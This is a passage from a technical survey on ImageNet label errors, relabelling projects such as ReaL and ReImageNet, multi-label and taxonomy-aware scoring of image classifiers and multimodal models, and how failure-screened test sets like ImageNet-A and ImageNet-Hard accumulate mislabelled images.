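| Which lighting and camera settings cause errors? | Photograph labelled pictures again | ImageNet-ES, ImageNet-ES Diverse | The picture on the screen or print |
| Does the model recognise a class in other styles? | Gather art and sketches | ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch | The class the artwork depicts, as judged by people |
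| Will the model work for these users, or at this site? | Collect images from that setting | VizWiz-Classification, WILDS | Annotators or specialists |
| What does viewpoint do on its own? | Render 3D models | The two studies of unusual poses | The class of the 3D model |
| How strong must a change of style or weather be to cause errors? | Generate images at rising strengths | CNS-Bench | The text prompt, with a filter tested on human labels |

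## Correcting labels and deciding which answers to accept

Most of these test sets take their labels, or at least their classes, from ImageNet. If the original photograph is mislabelled, a model that recognises the object is marked wrong at every severity of blur, even though the blur didn't cause the error. So testers need to know which answers are acceptable for the unchanged image before they can measure the effect of a change.

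### How a label can be wrong or incomplete

A *label error* is a label that names a class not in the image. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) gives two examples, a digital watch labelled "stopwatch" and a warplane labelled "projectile". *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a feather boa labelled "quill".

Other labels are right but incomplete. Beyer and colleagues found that 87% of the images in the "desktop computer" class also show a monitor and 78% show a keyboard, both of which are also ImageNet classes. Even a single object can have two valid labels. Every agaric is a mushroom, and a cardigan may be made of wool, which is also a class.

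Some ImageNet classes are duplicates. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the photographs in that class show ordinary sunglasses, which have their own class. "Laptop" and "notebook computer" are also duplicates. Other class names are wrong for nearly all of their pictures. According to Kisel and colleagues, almost every image labeled "black-footed ferret" shows a domestic ferret.

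Some objects have no matching class. One validation photograph shows a chinchilla, and the nearest class is "hamster". Some photographs contain no object from any class, so whatever a standard classifier answers will be wrong.

### Letting people compare labels

The original ImageNet workers judged one label at a time. Tsipras and colleagues tested what happens when people can compare labels. For each of 10,000 validation images, ten per class, they collected the top five predictions of ten models. Adding the original label gave about 14 candidates per image. Workers first judged each candidate separately, as in the original procedure. For nearly 40% of the images, they accepted another label at least as often as the original one.

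A new group of workers then saw the most popular candidate labels side by side. They picked one label for each distinct object and identified the main object. These workers chose far fewer labels, which means much of the earlier confusion came from how the question was asked.

The workers found two or more objects in 2,156 of the 10,000 images. In 650 of those images, most workers chose a main object other than the labelled one. For example, a photograph labelled "pickelhaube" may mostly show a military uniform, which is also a class. Models often still predicted "pickelhaube", probably because they had learned that ImageNet tends to use that label when both are present.

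Tsipras and colleagues found that top-1 accuracy was about ten points lower on images with several objects. The gap almost vanished when they counted a prediction as correct if it named any of the objects. Accepting any of several valid labels is called *multi-label scoring*.

Beyer and colleagues applied the idea to the whole validation set in the same year. They called their labels ReaL, for "reassessed labels", and made them in four steps:

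1. They gathered candidate labels from 19 models, about 13 per image. Five experts labelled 256 images, and the team used these to pick six models whose candidates still covered 97.1% of the experts' labels. This cut the number of candidates to 7.4 per image.
2. If all the models agreed with the original label, the team kept it without review. That left 24,889 images to check.
3. Five raters looked at each image with up to eight candidates at once. They answered "yes" if they were 95% sure the object was there, "no" if they were 95% sure it wasn't, and "maybe" otherwise.
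4. A statistical model estimated how error-prone each rater was and combined the answers. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth rater, because it often came from a specialist website.

The result was 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team discarded the other 3,163 images, for which no label survived.

Beyer and colleagues then scored the original labels as if they were a model's predictions. The original labels matched the new ones on 90.02% of images. Two of the strongest classifiers of 2020 did slightly better, at 90.55% and 90.54%, so by this measure their predictions reflected what people see more accurately than the labels used to grade them.

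Some of the progress on the original labels came from models learning which object ImageNet's labels tend to name when a picture contains several. On the "desktop computer" class, a model that always named an object in the picture but chose among them at random would match the original label 29.9% of the time, while two leading models matched it 71.1% of the time. Among the weaker half of the models tested, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels was associated with a gain of 0.86 points on ReaL, compared with only 0.51 among the stronger half.

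Half of the ReaL labels were accepted because the models agreed with the original label, and no human checked them. If the models had all learned the same mistake from the training set, that mistake stayed in the labels.

### Expert review of the remaining mistakes

As models improve, their remaining errors include more cases that ordinary raters can't judge. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) therefore had a panel of five researchers examine every remaining mistake that ViT-3B, a strong model with three billion parameters, made on 20,000 validation photographs. Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues had already listed several valid labels for these photographs.

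The panellists reviewed ViT-3B's 676 apparent mistakes by looking up class definitions, browsing other images of each class and searching the web. In one case, the model had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background and found pictures of that city's taxis that matched the car. The panellists discussed every new prediction on which they disagreed, and sometimes one panellist had evidence that changed the outcome.

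The panel judged 298 of the 676 mistakes (44%) to be correct answers, unclear cases or faults in the labels. This raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. In most of the 378 real mistakes, the model confused similar things, such as two breeds of dog. In about 14%, it seemed to have relied on misleading cues, as when it answered "desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and mouse but no computer. The panel called 41% of the mistakes "major", meaning that a person who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong. They published a small test set, ImageNet-M, of 68 major mistakes that several models shared.

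A newer model gave 198 answers that nobody had reviewed, and 92 of those were also correct or were for images with a faulty label. A list of accepted answers contains only those that earlier models or annotators gave. If a new model gives a different correct answer, it is marked wrong until someone checks it, which lowers scores most for the models that differ most from earlier ones.

The review was also limited, as Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge, because they examined only answers that counted as wrong. When a model's answer matched a wrong label, it counted as right, so they didn't examine it.

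### ReImageNet

Volkov and colleagues avoided this by relabelling all 50,000 validation images from scratch, and they call the result ReImageNet. The seven annotators weren't specialists in most of the subjects, but the team trained them, gave them feedback and answered questions in a group chat.

Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, so each annotator worked on a group of related classes, typically about seven. Before labelling, the annotator looked through the group's photographs and wrote a definition of each class based on what the photographs showed. For instance, WordNet defines "ear" as a spike of grain, but the photographs mostly show corn on the cob. The team generally preferred renaming a class to discarding its images.

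The annotators drew a box around each object that belongs to one of the 1,000 classes and stands out when a person first looks at the picture. The team had originally asked for every visible object, but annotators zoomed in and found car wheels and socks a few dozen pixels wide, which they could identify only from the surroundings. That instruction gave no point at which to stop, so the labels came to depend on how hard each person had looked. The first-viewing rule still requires judgement, but annotators are judging what a viewer would normally notice.

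Annotators could also mark special cases, such as a toy or drawing of the object, a reflection, or an object identifiable only from visible text. The counts were as follows.

| Labels found in the image | Original label accepted | Original label rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 28,685 | 2,763 | 31,448 |
| Several | 15,279 | 1,387 | 16,666 |
| None | 0 | 1,886 | 1,886 |
| Total | 43,964 | 6,036 | 50,000 |

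The original label is therefore wrong for about 12% of the images, including the 3.8% that show no ImageNet class. A third of the images (33.3%) have several labels, whereas ReaL found 14.9% and Tsipras and colleagues found 21.6%. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to the early period when annotators labelled everything they could find, so it depends partly on the instructions annotators were given as well as on the images.

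### Suggestions from models

To help the annotators, an object detector proposed up to five boxes per image, and an image-text model listed its 20 most likely classes with example photographs. The list guards against forgetting a class, but it may also lead annotators to accept a plausible suggestion they would not have thought of themselves.

An experiment by Kisel and colleagues shows that both effects could be present. They selected images from an earlier round of the same project for which the annotators' labels did not include the original label. Annotators reviewed each image again with four sets of labels, shown in random order without their sources: their team's own labels, the original label, and the predictions of GPT-4o and SigLIP 2. When GPT-4o's prediction differed from the team's labels, the annotators adopted it about half the time, either alone or alongside their own. GPT-4o's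 measured accuracy on all the selected images rose from 34% to 55%.

Many of the changes were probably real corrections, since even trained annotators miss things. But some of the rise could come from annotators agreeing with the suggestions they were shown. Hiding the models' names keeps annotators from deferring to a well-known model, but its answer can still influence them. To measure this influence, a tester could have a second group label a sample of images without suggestions. The influence matters most when the model that made the suggestions, or a closely related one, is later scored on the labels.

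Volkov and colleagues nevertheless used suggestions from multimodal language models in a second round of checking, which was unfinished when they published. They conclude that people and models together label better than either alone, though neither replaces a specialist for difficult wildlife. An expert who relabelled 159 photographs from four classes in the weasel family accepted only 70% of the original labels.

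### How the new labels change the scores

Let $p_i$ be a model's prediction for image $i$ and $L_i$ the set of labels that annotators gave it. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the list of duplicate pairs, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer", and $N$ the images with no listed class. ReImageNet first adds the duplicates to the accepted labels,

$$L_i^*=L_i\cup\{b : \{a,b\}\in\mathcal{E}\text{ for some }a\in L_i\},$$

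and then computes accuracy over a set of images $I$ as

$$\text{Acc}=\frac{1}{|I\setminus N|}\sum_{i\in I\setminus N}\big[p_i\in L_i^*\big],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the prediction is in the accepted set and 0 otherwise. If annotators found a notebook computer and a desk, the answers "notebook computer", "laptop" and "desk" each score 1, and "lamp" scores 0.

Evaluators must choose how to score the images in $N$. In their earlier study of 31,250 images, Kisel and colleagues counted every answer on such images as correct, which gave all models full credit on 4.3% of the test. ReImageNet excludes these images.

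The table shows the accuracy of five models on the remaining 48,114 images. The last two columns cover the 4,150 images where the annotators found a listed class but rejected the original label.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Change | Original rejected, one new label | Original rejected, several new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 | 46.1% | 40.2% |
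| Qwen3-VL | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 | 45.7% | 44.1% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 | 42.6% | 35.3% |
| DINOv3 | 86.49% | 87.69% | +1.20 | 35.9% | 30.1% |
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 | 35.6% | 29.8% |

GPT-5.4 gained five points and EVA-02 almost nothing, but many of EVA-02's individual results changed. On the 4,150 images with a rejected label, EVA-02 gave an accepted answer about 1,400 times, and each of those results went from wrong to right. Its total rose by only about 24 images, so at least 1,370 others must have gone from right to wrong. That can happen only where EVA-02 had given the original label and the annotators rejected it, so it had reproduced at least a third of these wrong labels.

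With 1,000 classes, a model would rarely do that by luck. Some of the wrong labels are mistakes a network might make by itself, such as confusing two nearly identical species of viper. But EVA-02 also trained on ImageNet's labelled images, which came from the same kind of search and the same voting procedure, so it could have learned the same errors there. Volkov and colleagues find that models that rely less on such training gain more from better labels, most clearly the language models.

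The gap between EVA-02 and GPT-5.4 shrinks from 18.8 points to 13.7, so faulty labels explain about five points of it.

Volkov and colleagues scored the same models with earlier teams' labels and found that even careful relabellings can disagree. Each row below uses the images that the earlier team covered, except those without a valid label.

| Earlier labels | EVA-02, earlier labels | EVA-02, ReImageNet | GPT-5.4, earlier labels | GPT-5.4, ReImageNet |
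|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReaL | 91.4% | 91.4% | 77.5% | 77.6% |
| Shankar's team | 96.3% | 91.2% | 78.2% | 77.4% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 84.7% | 91.0% | 73.9% | 77.4% |

Depending on who made the labels, EVA-02's accuracy ranges from 84.7% to 96.3%, and its lead over GPT-5.4 ranges from about 11 to 18 points. A multi-label score is meaningful only if the tester names the label set, and scores from different sets should not appear in one ranking.

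Researchers can also use the marks for special cases to study a shift within the standard test set. On 410 single-label images of toys, drawings and other representations, accuracy was lower than on single-label images in general by 9.8 points for EfficientNetV2 and 7.3 points for DINOv3. GPT-5.4 lost 2.3 points, which is within the margin of error for so few images. On 284 images where the object can be identified only by reading text, Qwen3-VL gained 15.6 points and EfficientNetV2 lost 6.7.

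All of these labels describe the unaltered photograph, so a tester who applies them to ImageNet-C is still using fixed-label scoring, with a longer and better list. If heavy blur hides the desk and leaves only the laptop visible, "desk" still counts as correct.

### Whether several labels make the test too easy

With multi-label scoring, a model that answers "desk" for a picture of a laptop gets full credit, even if the laptop fills most of the frame. Accuracy hardly rises with the number of accepted labels, even though each extra label gives the model another way to be right. EVA-02 scores 91.5% on images with one label, 90.7% on those with two and 92.3% on those with six or more. But Volkov and colleagues point out that images with many labels tend to be complicated scenes full of small objects. This extra difficulty may cancel out the benefit of accepting more labels, so the flat scores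 don't rule out such a benefit.

For their stricter test, they leave out boxes that already overlap, expand each remaining box in all four directions as far as it can go without touching another, and crop the photograph to the expanded box. This gives 38,628 crops, each with exactly one annotated object, so only that object's label counts as correct.

| Model | Full images | Single-object crops | Change |
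|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.4% | 77.8% | −13.6 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | 89.0% | 78.9% | −10.1 |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 74.4% | −13.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 75.4% | 65.8% | −9.6 |

Every model does much worse, and SigLIP 2 overtakes EVA-02. When an image has only one box, the crop expands to the whole image, so most of the loss presumably comes from images with several boxes. In those images, the models often recognised something in the full image but not each object separately.

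Leniency can't explain the whole drop. A crop removes context that people also use, and the cropped object may be small or off to the side in the original picture. Cropping is also a distribution shift for a network trained on full photographs. When Volkov and colleagues cropped tightly to the boxes, without expanding them, EVA-02's accuracy fell to 58.0%.

Two other strict measures use the whole photograph. The first uses only the 31,448 images with a single label, where there is no second object to name. EVA-02 scores 91.5% on these and GPT-5.4 scores 77.9%, nearly the same as on the full set. The second uses 323 crowded images in which all the objects that annotators marked as immediately noticeable share one label. GPT-5.4 gives that label for 79.6% of these images and EVA-02 for 74.3%. The sample is small, but it suggests that EVA-02's advantage may not extend to naming what people notice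 first.

So the objection matters somewhat for crowded pictures but little for the overall score. The crops are the better guide for an application that must find one particular object, while multi-label scoring suits one that only has to name any object in the picture.

### Estimating label errors in other test sets

Relabelling every shifted test set would take years, so Volkov and colleagues estimated the number of label errors from the predictions of two models, GPT-5.4 and the largest SigLIP 2. These models tend to make different mistakes, so a label is suspect when both agree on a different answer.

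The two models are sometimes wrong together, however, so the team measured how often. On ImageNet validation images where the models agree, they compared the shared answer with the ReImageNet labels. Call the resulting error rate $\hat\varepsilon_{\text{IN}}$. On another test set, let $n$ be the number of images on which the models agree and $\hat\varepsilon_{\text{set}}$ the share of those on which their answer differs from the label. The estimated number of wrong labels is then

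$$\hat N_{\text{err}}=(\hat\varepsilon_{\text{set}}-\hat\varepsilon_{\text{IN}})\,n .$$

On ImageNetV2, the models make the same prediction for 6,801 images, and that prediction differs from the label on 11.15% of them. Their shared error rate on the validation set is 4.74%. The difference is 6.41 percentage points, so the estimate is $0.0641\times 6{,}801\approx 436$ images.

| Test set | Images | Models agree | Shared errors, validation set | Differs from label | Estimated wrong labels | Share of set |
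|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 6,801 | 4.74% | 11.15% | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 3,541 | 2.57% | 14.80% | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 22,622 | 2.97% | 4.99% | 456 | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 33,120 | 4.74% | 13.38% | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 11,916 | 5.30% | 8.96% | 436 | 2.3% |
| CounterAnimal | 13,334 | 10,444 | 1.95% | 4.76% | 293 | 2.2% |

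CounterAnimal uses animal photographs to test whether models rely on the background. The shared error rate varies from row to row because the team computed it only on the classes in each set.

Volkov and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because the method misses wrong labels on images where the models disagree. But the bound holds only if the models agree on a wrong answer no more often on the new images than on the validation set. Sketches, odd viewpoints and misleading backgrounds are chosen because they cause mistakes. If both models mistake a crude sketch of a wolf for a husky, the method counts the correct label "wolf" as an error.

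A second problem is that the validation set has several accepted labels per image, while the other sets usually have one. If both models answer "table" for an ObjectNet image of a teapot on a table, the method counts a label error, though the label is only incomplete. The figures are best used as a guide to where to look for label errors, and a tester should look at a sample of the suspect images. ImageNet-A needs particular care because its makers kept only images that a model had misclassified. Selecting images this way concentrates label errors. In the similar set ImageNet-Hard, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds no correct label for 32% of the images that come from the ImageNet validation set and have a clear new annotation.

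### Models that answer in words

The simplest way to get a class from a multimodal language model is to ask a multiple-choice question. *Revisiting MLLMs* (2024) tested language models this way and challenged an earlier finding that they were poor classifiers. But the format makes the task much easier. Kisel and colleagues gave two models the same 625 images with different sets of options. The table shows how often each model picked the original label.

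| Options | GPT-4o | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|
| Label and three random classes | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Label and three classes with similar names | 95.9% | 88.6% |
| Label and three classes that EVA-02 confuses with it | 90.7% | 79.9% |
| All 1,000 classes | 74.7% | 42.6% |

When the alternatives are random, two very different models look equally good. The format also hides label errors. The original label was wrong for 88 of the 625 images, but GPT-4o still chose it nearly every time because the other three options were worse.

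The second approach is to put all 1,000 class names in the prompt. Models sometimes answer with a name that isn't on the list, which earlier studies counted as an error. Kisel and colleagues instead used a text encoder, a network that turns words into a list of numbers, to replace each such answer with the class name whose numbers were closest to the answer's. The third approach gives the model no list and uses the same method to match every answer to a class name. The accuracies below use the corrected labels for 31,250 images.

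| Model | Answers off the list | List, off-list answers wrong | List, off-list answers converted | No list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 81.3% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5% | 71.4% | 74.4% | 76.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9% | 72.4% | 72.6% | 68.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% | 52.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% |

No method is best for every model, since two do better with the list and two without it. Qwen3-VL comes within a point of GPT-4o only when neither has the list. The choice of method also affects the ReImageNet results, because Volkov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 without a list. If a list would help GPT-5.4 as much as it helped GPT-4o, several more points of GPT-5.4's gap to EVA-02 come from the test format.

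The conversion is crude. On images that contain a listed class, it turned only 334 of GPT-4o's 1,427 off-list answers into an accepted class. Qwen3-VL's accuracy without a list ranged from 57.7% to 68.7% on the original labels, depending on the text encoder and how the class names were phrased. Text encoders can also match names that are similar in wording but not in meaning. For example, one encoder puts "lens cap" closest to "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap".

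Conversion also fails when the right answer has no matching class. Even if a model correctly answers "chinchilla" for the chinchilla, the software must choose one of the 1,000 listed names. Off-list answers were most common on images with no listed class, at 16.4% for GPT-4o.

Small details of the test setup can matter as much as the choice of method. Kisel and colleagues sent images to GPT-4o in batches of ten. Its accuracy on the original labels was 75.8% when each batch mixed the classes and 86.0% when all ten images came from the same class, because the model tended to repeat one answer for the whole batch. ImageNet files are usually stored in one folder per class, so a tester who forgets to shuffle them could gain about ten points by accident. LLaVA-OneVision scored 42.6% when it answered with class names and 7.7% when it had to give class numbers.

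### Answers that are right but too general

Top-1 accuracy gives the answer "terrier" no credit if the label is "Norfolk terrier". Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, give partial credit by placing both the answer and the label on a tree of categories. Write $\text{anc}(v)$ for the set that contains category $v$ and everything above it in the tree. For an answer $p$ and a label $y$,

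$$\text{precision}=\frac{|\text{anc}(p)\cap\text{anc}(y)|}{|\text{anc}(p)|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|\text{anc}(p)\cap\text{anc}(y)|}{|\text{anc}(y)|}.$$

Anything false in the answer lowers precision, and anything left out lowers recall. The scores for a test set are averages over its images. In a simple tree, for example, the path to the label might be thing, animal, dog, terrier, Norfolk terrier.

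| Answer | Precision | Recall | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norfolk terrier | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Terrier | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Norwich terrier | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Dog | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.75 |

The harmonic mean combines the two numbers, and here it ranks the false answer "Norwich terrier" above the true answer "dog". Someone who prefers a vague answer to a wrong one should look at precision first. The numbers also depend on the tree. Adding two more levels between "animal" and "dog" would raise the score of every answer in the last three rows that doesn't already score 1.

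The answer still has to be placed on the tree. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues tested whether common measures of text similarity could replace the tree, using pairs of categories a known distance apart. The measures agreed poorly with the tree. For species names, the rank correlation between precision and a standard sentence encoder's similarity scores was 0.02. The best measure, which compared the text with a photograph rather than another text, reached only 0.35.

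Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, do without a tree. A second language model reads the answer and the label and sorts the answer into one of six categories, which earn these points:

| Category | Example for the label "Norfolk terrier" | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Norwich terrier | none |
| Refusal | I don't know | 1 |
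| Generic | Dog | 2 |
| Less specific | Terrier | 3 |
| Specific | Norfolk terrier | 4 |
| More specific | A named type of Norfolk terrier | 4 |

*Correctness* is the share of answers that aren't wrong, and *specificity* is the average number of points those answers earn, divided by 4. Suppose a model gives 60 specific answers, 20 generic answers, 10 refusals and 10 wrong answers. Its correctness is 90%, and its specificity is $(60\times4+20\times2+10\times1)/(90\times4)=81\%$.

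On photographs of cars and aircraft, where the labels name particular models, almost 75% of Qwen2.5-VL's answers were generic. The model could often give a more specific correct answer. When Angheben and colleagues drew 64 answers per image and kept the best one, both scores rose considerably. This gives an upper limit but isn't a usable method, because picking the best answer requires the label. Asking the model to be specific made its answers more detailed but also more often wrong. A tester who compares two models should therefore give them the same instructions about detail and report both scores.

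This scheme scores refusals generously. A model that refuses every time has a correctness of 100%, and only its specificity of 25% shows that something is wrong. Converting each answer to the nearest class name errs in the other direction, because it assigns a class even to "I don't know". About 6% of GPT-4o's off-list answers were refusals of this kind. It is safer to count refusals separately, but a count alone doesn't distinguish a refusal on a sharp photograph of a terrier from one on a completely black frame. To distinguish them, the tester has to find out which images people can still recognise.

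## Test sets made of images that models get wrong

Once the best models get more than 90% of a test set right, most of its images no longer help to compare them. Builders of new test sets often respond with a *failure screen*, a rule that keeps an image only if chosen models misclassify it. The screen is meant to keep hard images, but it also keeps mislabelled ones, because a model that classifies a mislabelled image correctly is counted as wrong. Haolin Guo measured this effect in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) and found that mislabelled images can make up most of what a strict screen keeps.

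### Why builders discard the easy images

*Trivial or Impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff et al., 2021) tested 11 very different networks, including a vision transformer, a self-supervised network and CLIP, on the ImageNet validation set. An image counted as "trivial" if at least ten of the networks classified it correctly and "impossible" if at least ten got it wrong. Trivial images made up 46.0% of the set and impossible ones 11.5%, so only the remaining 42.5% could reveal much difference between the networks. With the trivial and impossible images removed, many pairs of networks that had seemed to fail on the same images had almost unrelated errors.

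People can see some of what makes an image difficult. In 81.4% of cases, volunteers shown one trivial and one impossible image picked the one that networks get right. The impossible images more often showed several kinds of object, had no clear main object, or showed the main object in an odd way.

Builders also want to remove images that a model can get right for a bad reason, such as recognising a cow by its green pasture. Deleting every image that a network classifies correctly removes the ones where this shortcut works.

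Meding and colleagues recommend removing the trivial and the impossible images alike. A failure screen removes only the trivial ones.

### Three screens, step by step

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A from unaltered photographs. They chose 200 ImageNet classes for which any confusion would be a serious mistake, such as calling a Persian cat a candle, and avoided overlapping classes such as "bee" and "honeycomb". They downloaded photographs that users had tagged on iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites. Two ResNet-50 networks classified ten crops of each photograph, choosing only among the 200 classes. The team deleted the photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They allowed each confusion at most 15 times, so that a few common ones would not fill the set. Finally, graduate students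 who had memorised the classes picked clear photographs that showed only one of them.

The team started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. They kept the 8,925 that the networks got wrong, then capped the number of repeated confusions, which left 1,452. The students chose 80 of these.

ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs. A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% of them correctly, though ordinary networks usually reach 90% or more on standard photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the students' accuracy at about 90%. Networks that weren't used to select the images also did badly, so the failures weren't specific to two copies of ResNet-50. The set is no longer hard for the best models. The best of Guo's 103 classifiers scored 91.5% on a sample of 600 images.

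Some of the difficulty came from how the photographs were framed. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58% just by enlarging each photograph and cropping to the centre. To make a test that no choice of crop could solve, they resized each candidate image to 36 scales, cropped it at nine positions per scale, and kept it only if CLIP ViT-L/14 got all 324 crops wrong. The candidates came from the ImageNet validation set, six kinds of ImageNet-C corruption, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

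This produced 13,925 images, which the team cleaned in three rounds:

1. They removed 295 hopeless cases, including an entirely black image labelled "great white shark".
2. One researcher looked through the rest and flagged 3,133 doubtful labels. Three students reviewed all of these and 38 others reviewed 50 each. A flagged image stayed if all three accepted it, or if two did and every other student who saw it agreed. This removed 2,280 images.
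3. They dropped 370 images from easily confused classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

Taesiri and colleagues estimated that 14.7% of the 10,980 remaining images still had faulty labels. The best network they tested, EfficientNet-L2, scored 39.0%, compared with 88.4% on ImageNet. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 1.86%, but a low score was almost certain because it was the model used to screen the images. All 68 models they tested from OpenCLIP, a family of image-text models trained in a similar way, scored below 16%. A small vision transformer trained on ImageNet scored 18.5%, although the best OpenCLIP models are more accurate on the standard test set. Screening with one model therefore seems to lower the scores of similarly trained models too.

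Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, generated candidate images by prompting Stable Diffusion to combine each of 113 classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, for example a backpack in a wheat field. They used the class in the prompt as the label. CLIP classified about 94% of the images correctly, so they kept only those that three versions of CLIP and one ResNet-50 all misclassified. Screening with more models made the remaining images harder for models not used in the screening, but the increase in difficulty slowed after four models.

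Graduate students checked the remaining images, and the team then tested the labels by collecting answers from ten crowd workers per image. Each worker saw the class name and answered whether they could recognise that object in the image and whether the object shown could be used as a member of that class. The team included an obvious example, an obvious non-example and two repeated images, and discarded the answers of anyone who failed these checks. The final set has 4,835 images. ResNet-101's accuracy fell from 67.7% on ImageNet to 12.6% on this set, and CLIP ViT-B/16's fell from 68.0% to 21.9%.

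Zhang and colleagues also report 72.0% for MiniGPT-4 and 49.7% for LLaVA, two early multimodal language models. These figures aren't comparable with the others, because the models only had to choose between the right class and the wrong class that CLIP rated most likely. Random guessing would score 50% on this task, about the same as LLaVA.

### The share of survivors with a wrong label

To count the label errors that a screen collects, Guo needed images whose true contents were known. The ImageNet validation set has two full human relabellings, ReImageNet by Volkov and colleagues and the earlier ReaL by Beyer and colleagues. Guo used ReImageNet as the main source of true labels and ReaL as a check. Guo counted an image as mislabelled if the annotators had marked neither its original class nor a duplicate of that class as present. After excluding the 2% of images with an unsure annotation,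 Guo found that 11.1% of the rest were mislabelled.

The 103 classifiers fall into three families: 67 trained with ImageNet labels, 22 image-text models, and 14 trained on very large collections and then fitted to the ImageNet classes. Guo used 66 of the first family to study how the share of wrong labels changes as a screen gets stricter. A single ResNet-50 misclassifies about a quarter of the validation images, and 28% of those are mislabelled. All 66 classifiers misclassify 1,892 images, and 61% of those are mislabelled. Under the ReaL labels, that share is 69%.

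A short calculation explains the increase. Start with $N$ images, of which a share $\pi$ have wrong labels. Let $f$ be the share of all images that survive the screen and $c$ the share of wrongly labelled images that survive. The survivors number $Nf$, and $N\pi c$ of them are mislabelled, so the share of wrong labels among survivors is

$$\theta=\frac{N\pi c}{Nf}=\frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

The share of wrong labels rises whenever $c$ is larger than $f$, that is, whenever mislabelled images survive more often than images in general. For the screen that requires all 66 classifiers to fail, $\theta$ is 61%, $\pi$ is 11.1% and $f$ is 3.8%. Working backwards,

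$$c=\frac{\theta f}{\pi}=\frac{0.61\times0.038}{0.111}\approx 21\%,\qquad \frac{(1-\theta)f}{1-\pi}=\frac{0.39\times0.038}{0.889}\approx 1.7\%.$$

The second figure is the survival rate of correctly labelled images. A mislabelled image is therefore about 12 times as likely to survive as a correctly labelled one. Nearly four in five mislabelled images still drop out, because at least one of the 66 classifiers gave them the same wrong label as ImageNet.

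Only 11% of the 1,892 images show what a builder of such a test set hopes to find, which is a single, correctly labelled object that none of the classifiers named. Another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects.

Label errors appear to play a larger part in making images impossible than Meding and colleagues concluded, judging by their own follow-up experiment. They drew 100 trivial, 100 impossible and 100 intermediate images, removed those with known label errors, and cut the groups to equal size, which left 57 in each. One group must therefore have lost 43 images, presumably the impossible one, which is close to what Guo found with a similarly strict screen. Most impossible images may still have correct labels, but the errors among them are far from negligible.

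### Where the fitted curve works

Guo built 482 screens from the 66 classifiers by varying how many had to fail and how many crops each could try. Except for screens that used a grid of zoomed crops, they lay close to a single curve. It has the form $c=e^{a}f^{\beta}$, which gives

$$\hat\theta=\pi\,e^{a}f^{\beta-1}.$$

For screens made stricter by adding models, the fit gives $a=0.389$ and $\beta=0.581$. Each time the share of images kept halves, the share of wrong labels among them grows by a factor of $2^{0.419}$, or about 1.34. ImageNet-D's rule keeps 10.8% of the validation set. The fit predicts that a share of $0.111\times e^{0.389}\times 0.108^{-0.419}\approx 0.42$ of these images have wrong labels, and the measured share is 41.4%.

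The curve also predicted screens built from the other two model families, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points for each. This is good evidence that the curve doesn't depend on one type of model, but these screens used the same 50,000 images. The table also includes the published rules and ImageNetV2, which another team had relabelled by hand.

| Rule | Images that survive | Mislabelled, measured | Mislabelled, predicted |
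|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's, on the validation set | 10.8% | 41.4% | 41.5% |
| ImageNet-Hard's, on the validation set | 3.3% | 53.6% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-A's, with its 200 classes | 2.3% | 24.1% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet-A's, with all 1,000 classes | 6.9% | 28.1% | about 32% |
| One ResNet-50 fails, on ImageNetV2 | 36.8% | 27.1% | 26.5% |
| At least 50 of 66 fail, on ImageNetV2 | 20.6% | 42.8% | 33.5% |
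| All 66 fail, on ImageNetV2 | 7.3% | 66.7% | 45.7% |

The large miss for ImageNet-A comes from restricting the network's answers to 200 classes. The network can't confuse a dragonfly with anything in the other 800, so it fails on fewer images. The restriction prevents failures about as often for mislabelled images as for correctly labelled ones, so $c$ and $f$ shrink together and $\theta$ barely moves. On the curve, however, a smaller $f$ corresponds to a more selective screen.

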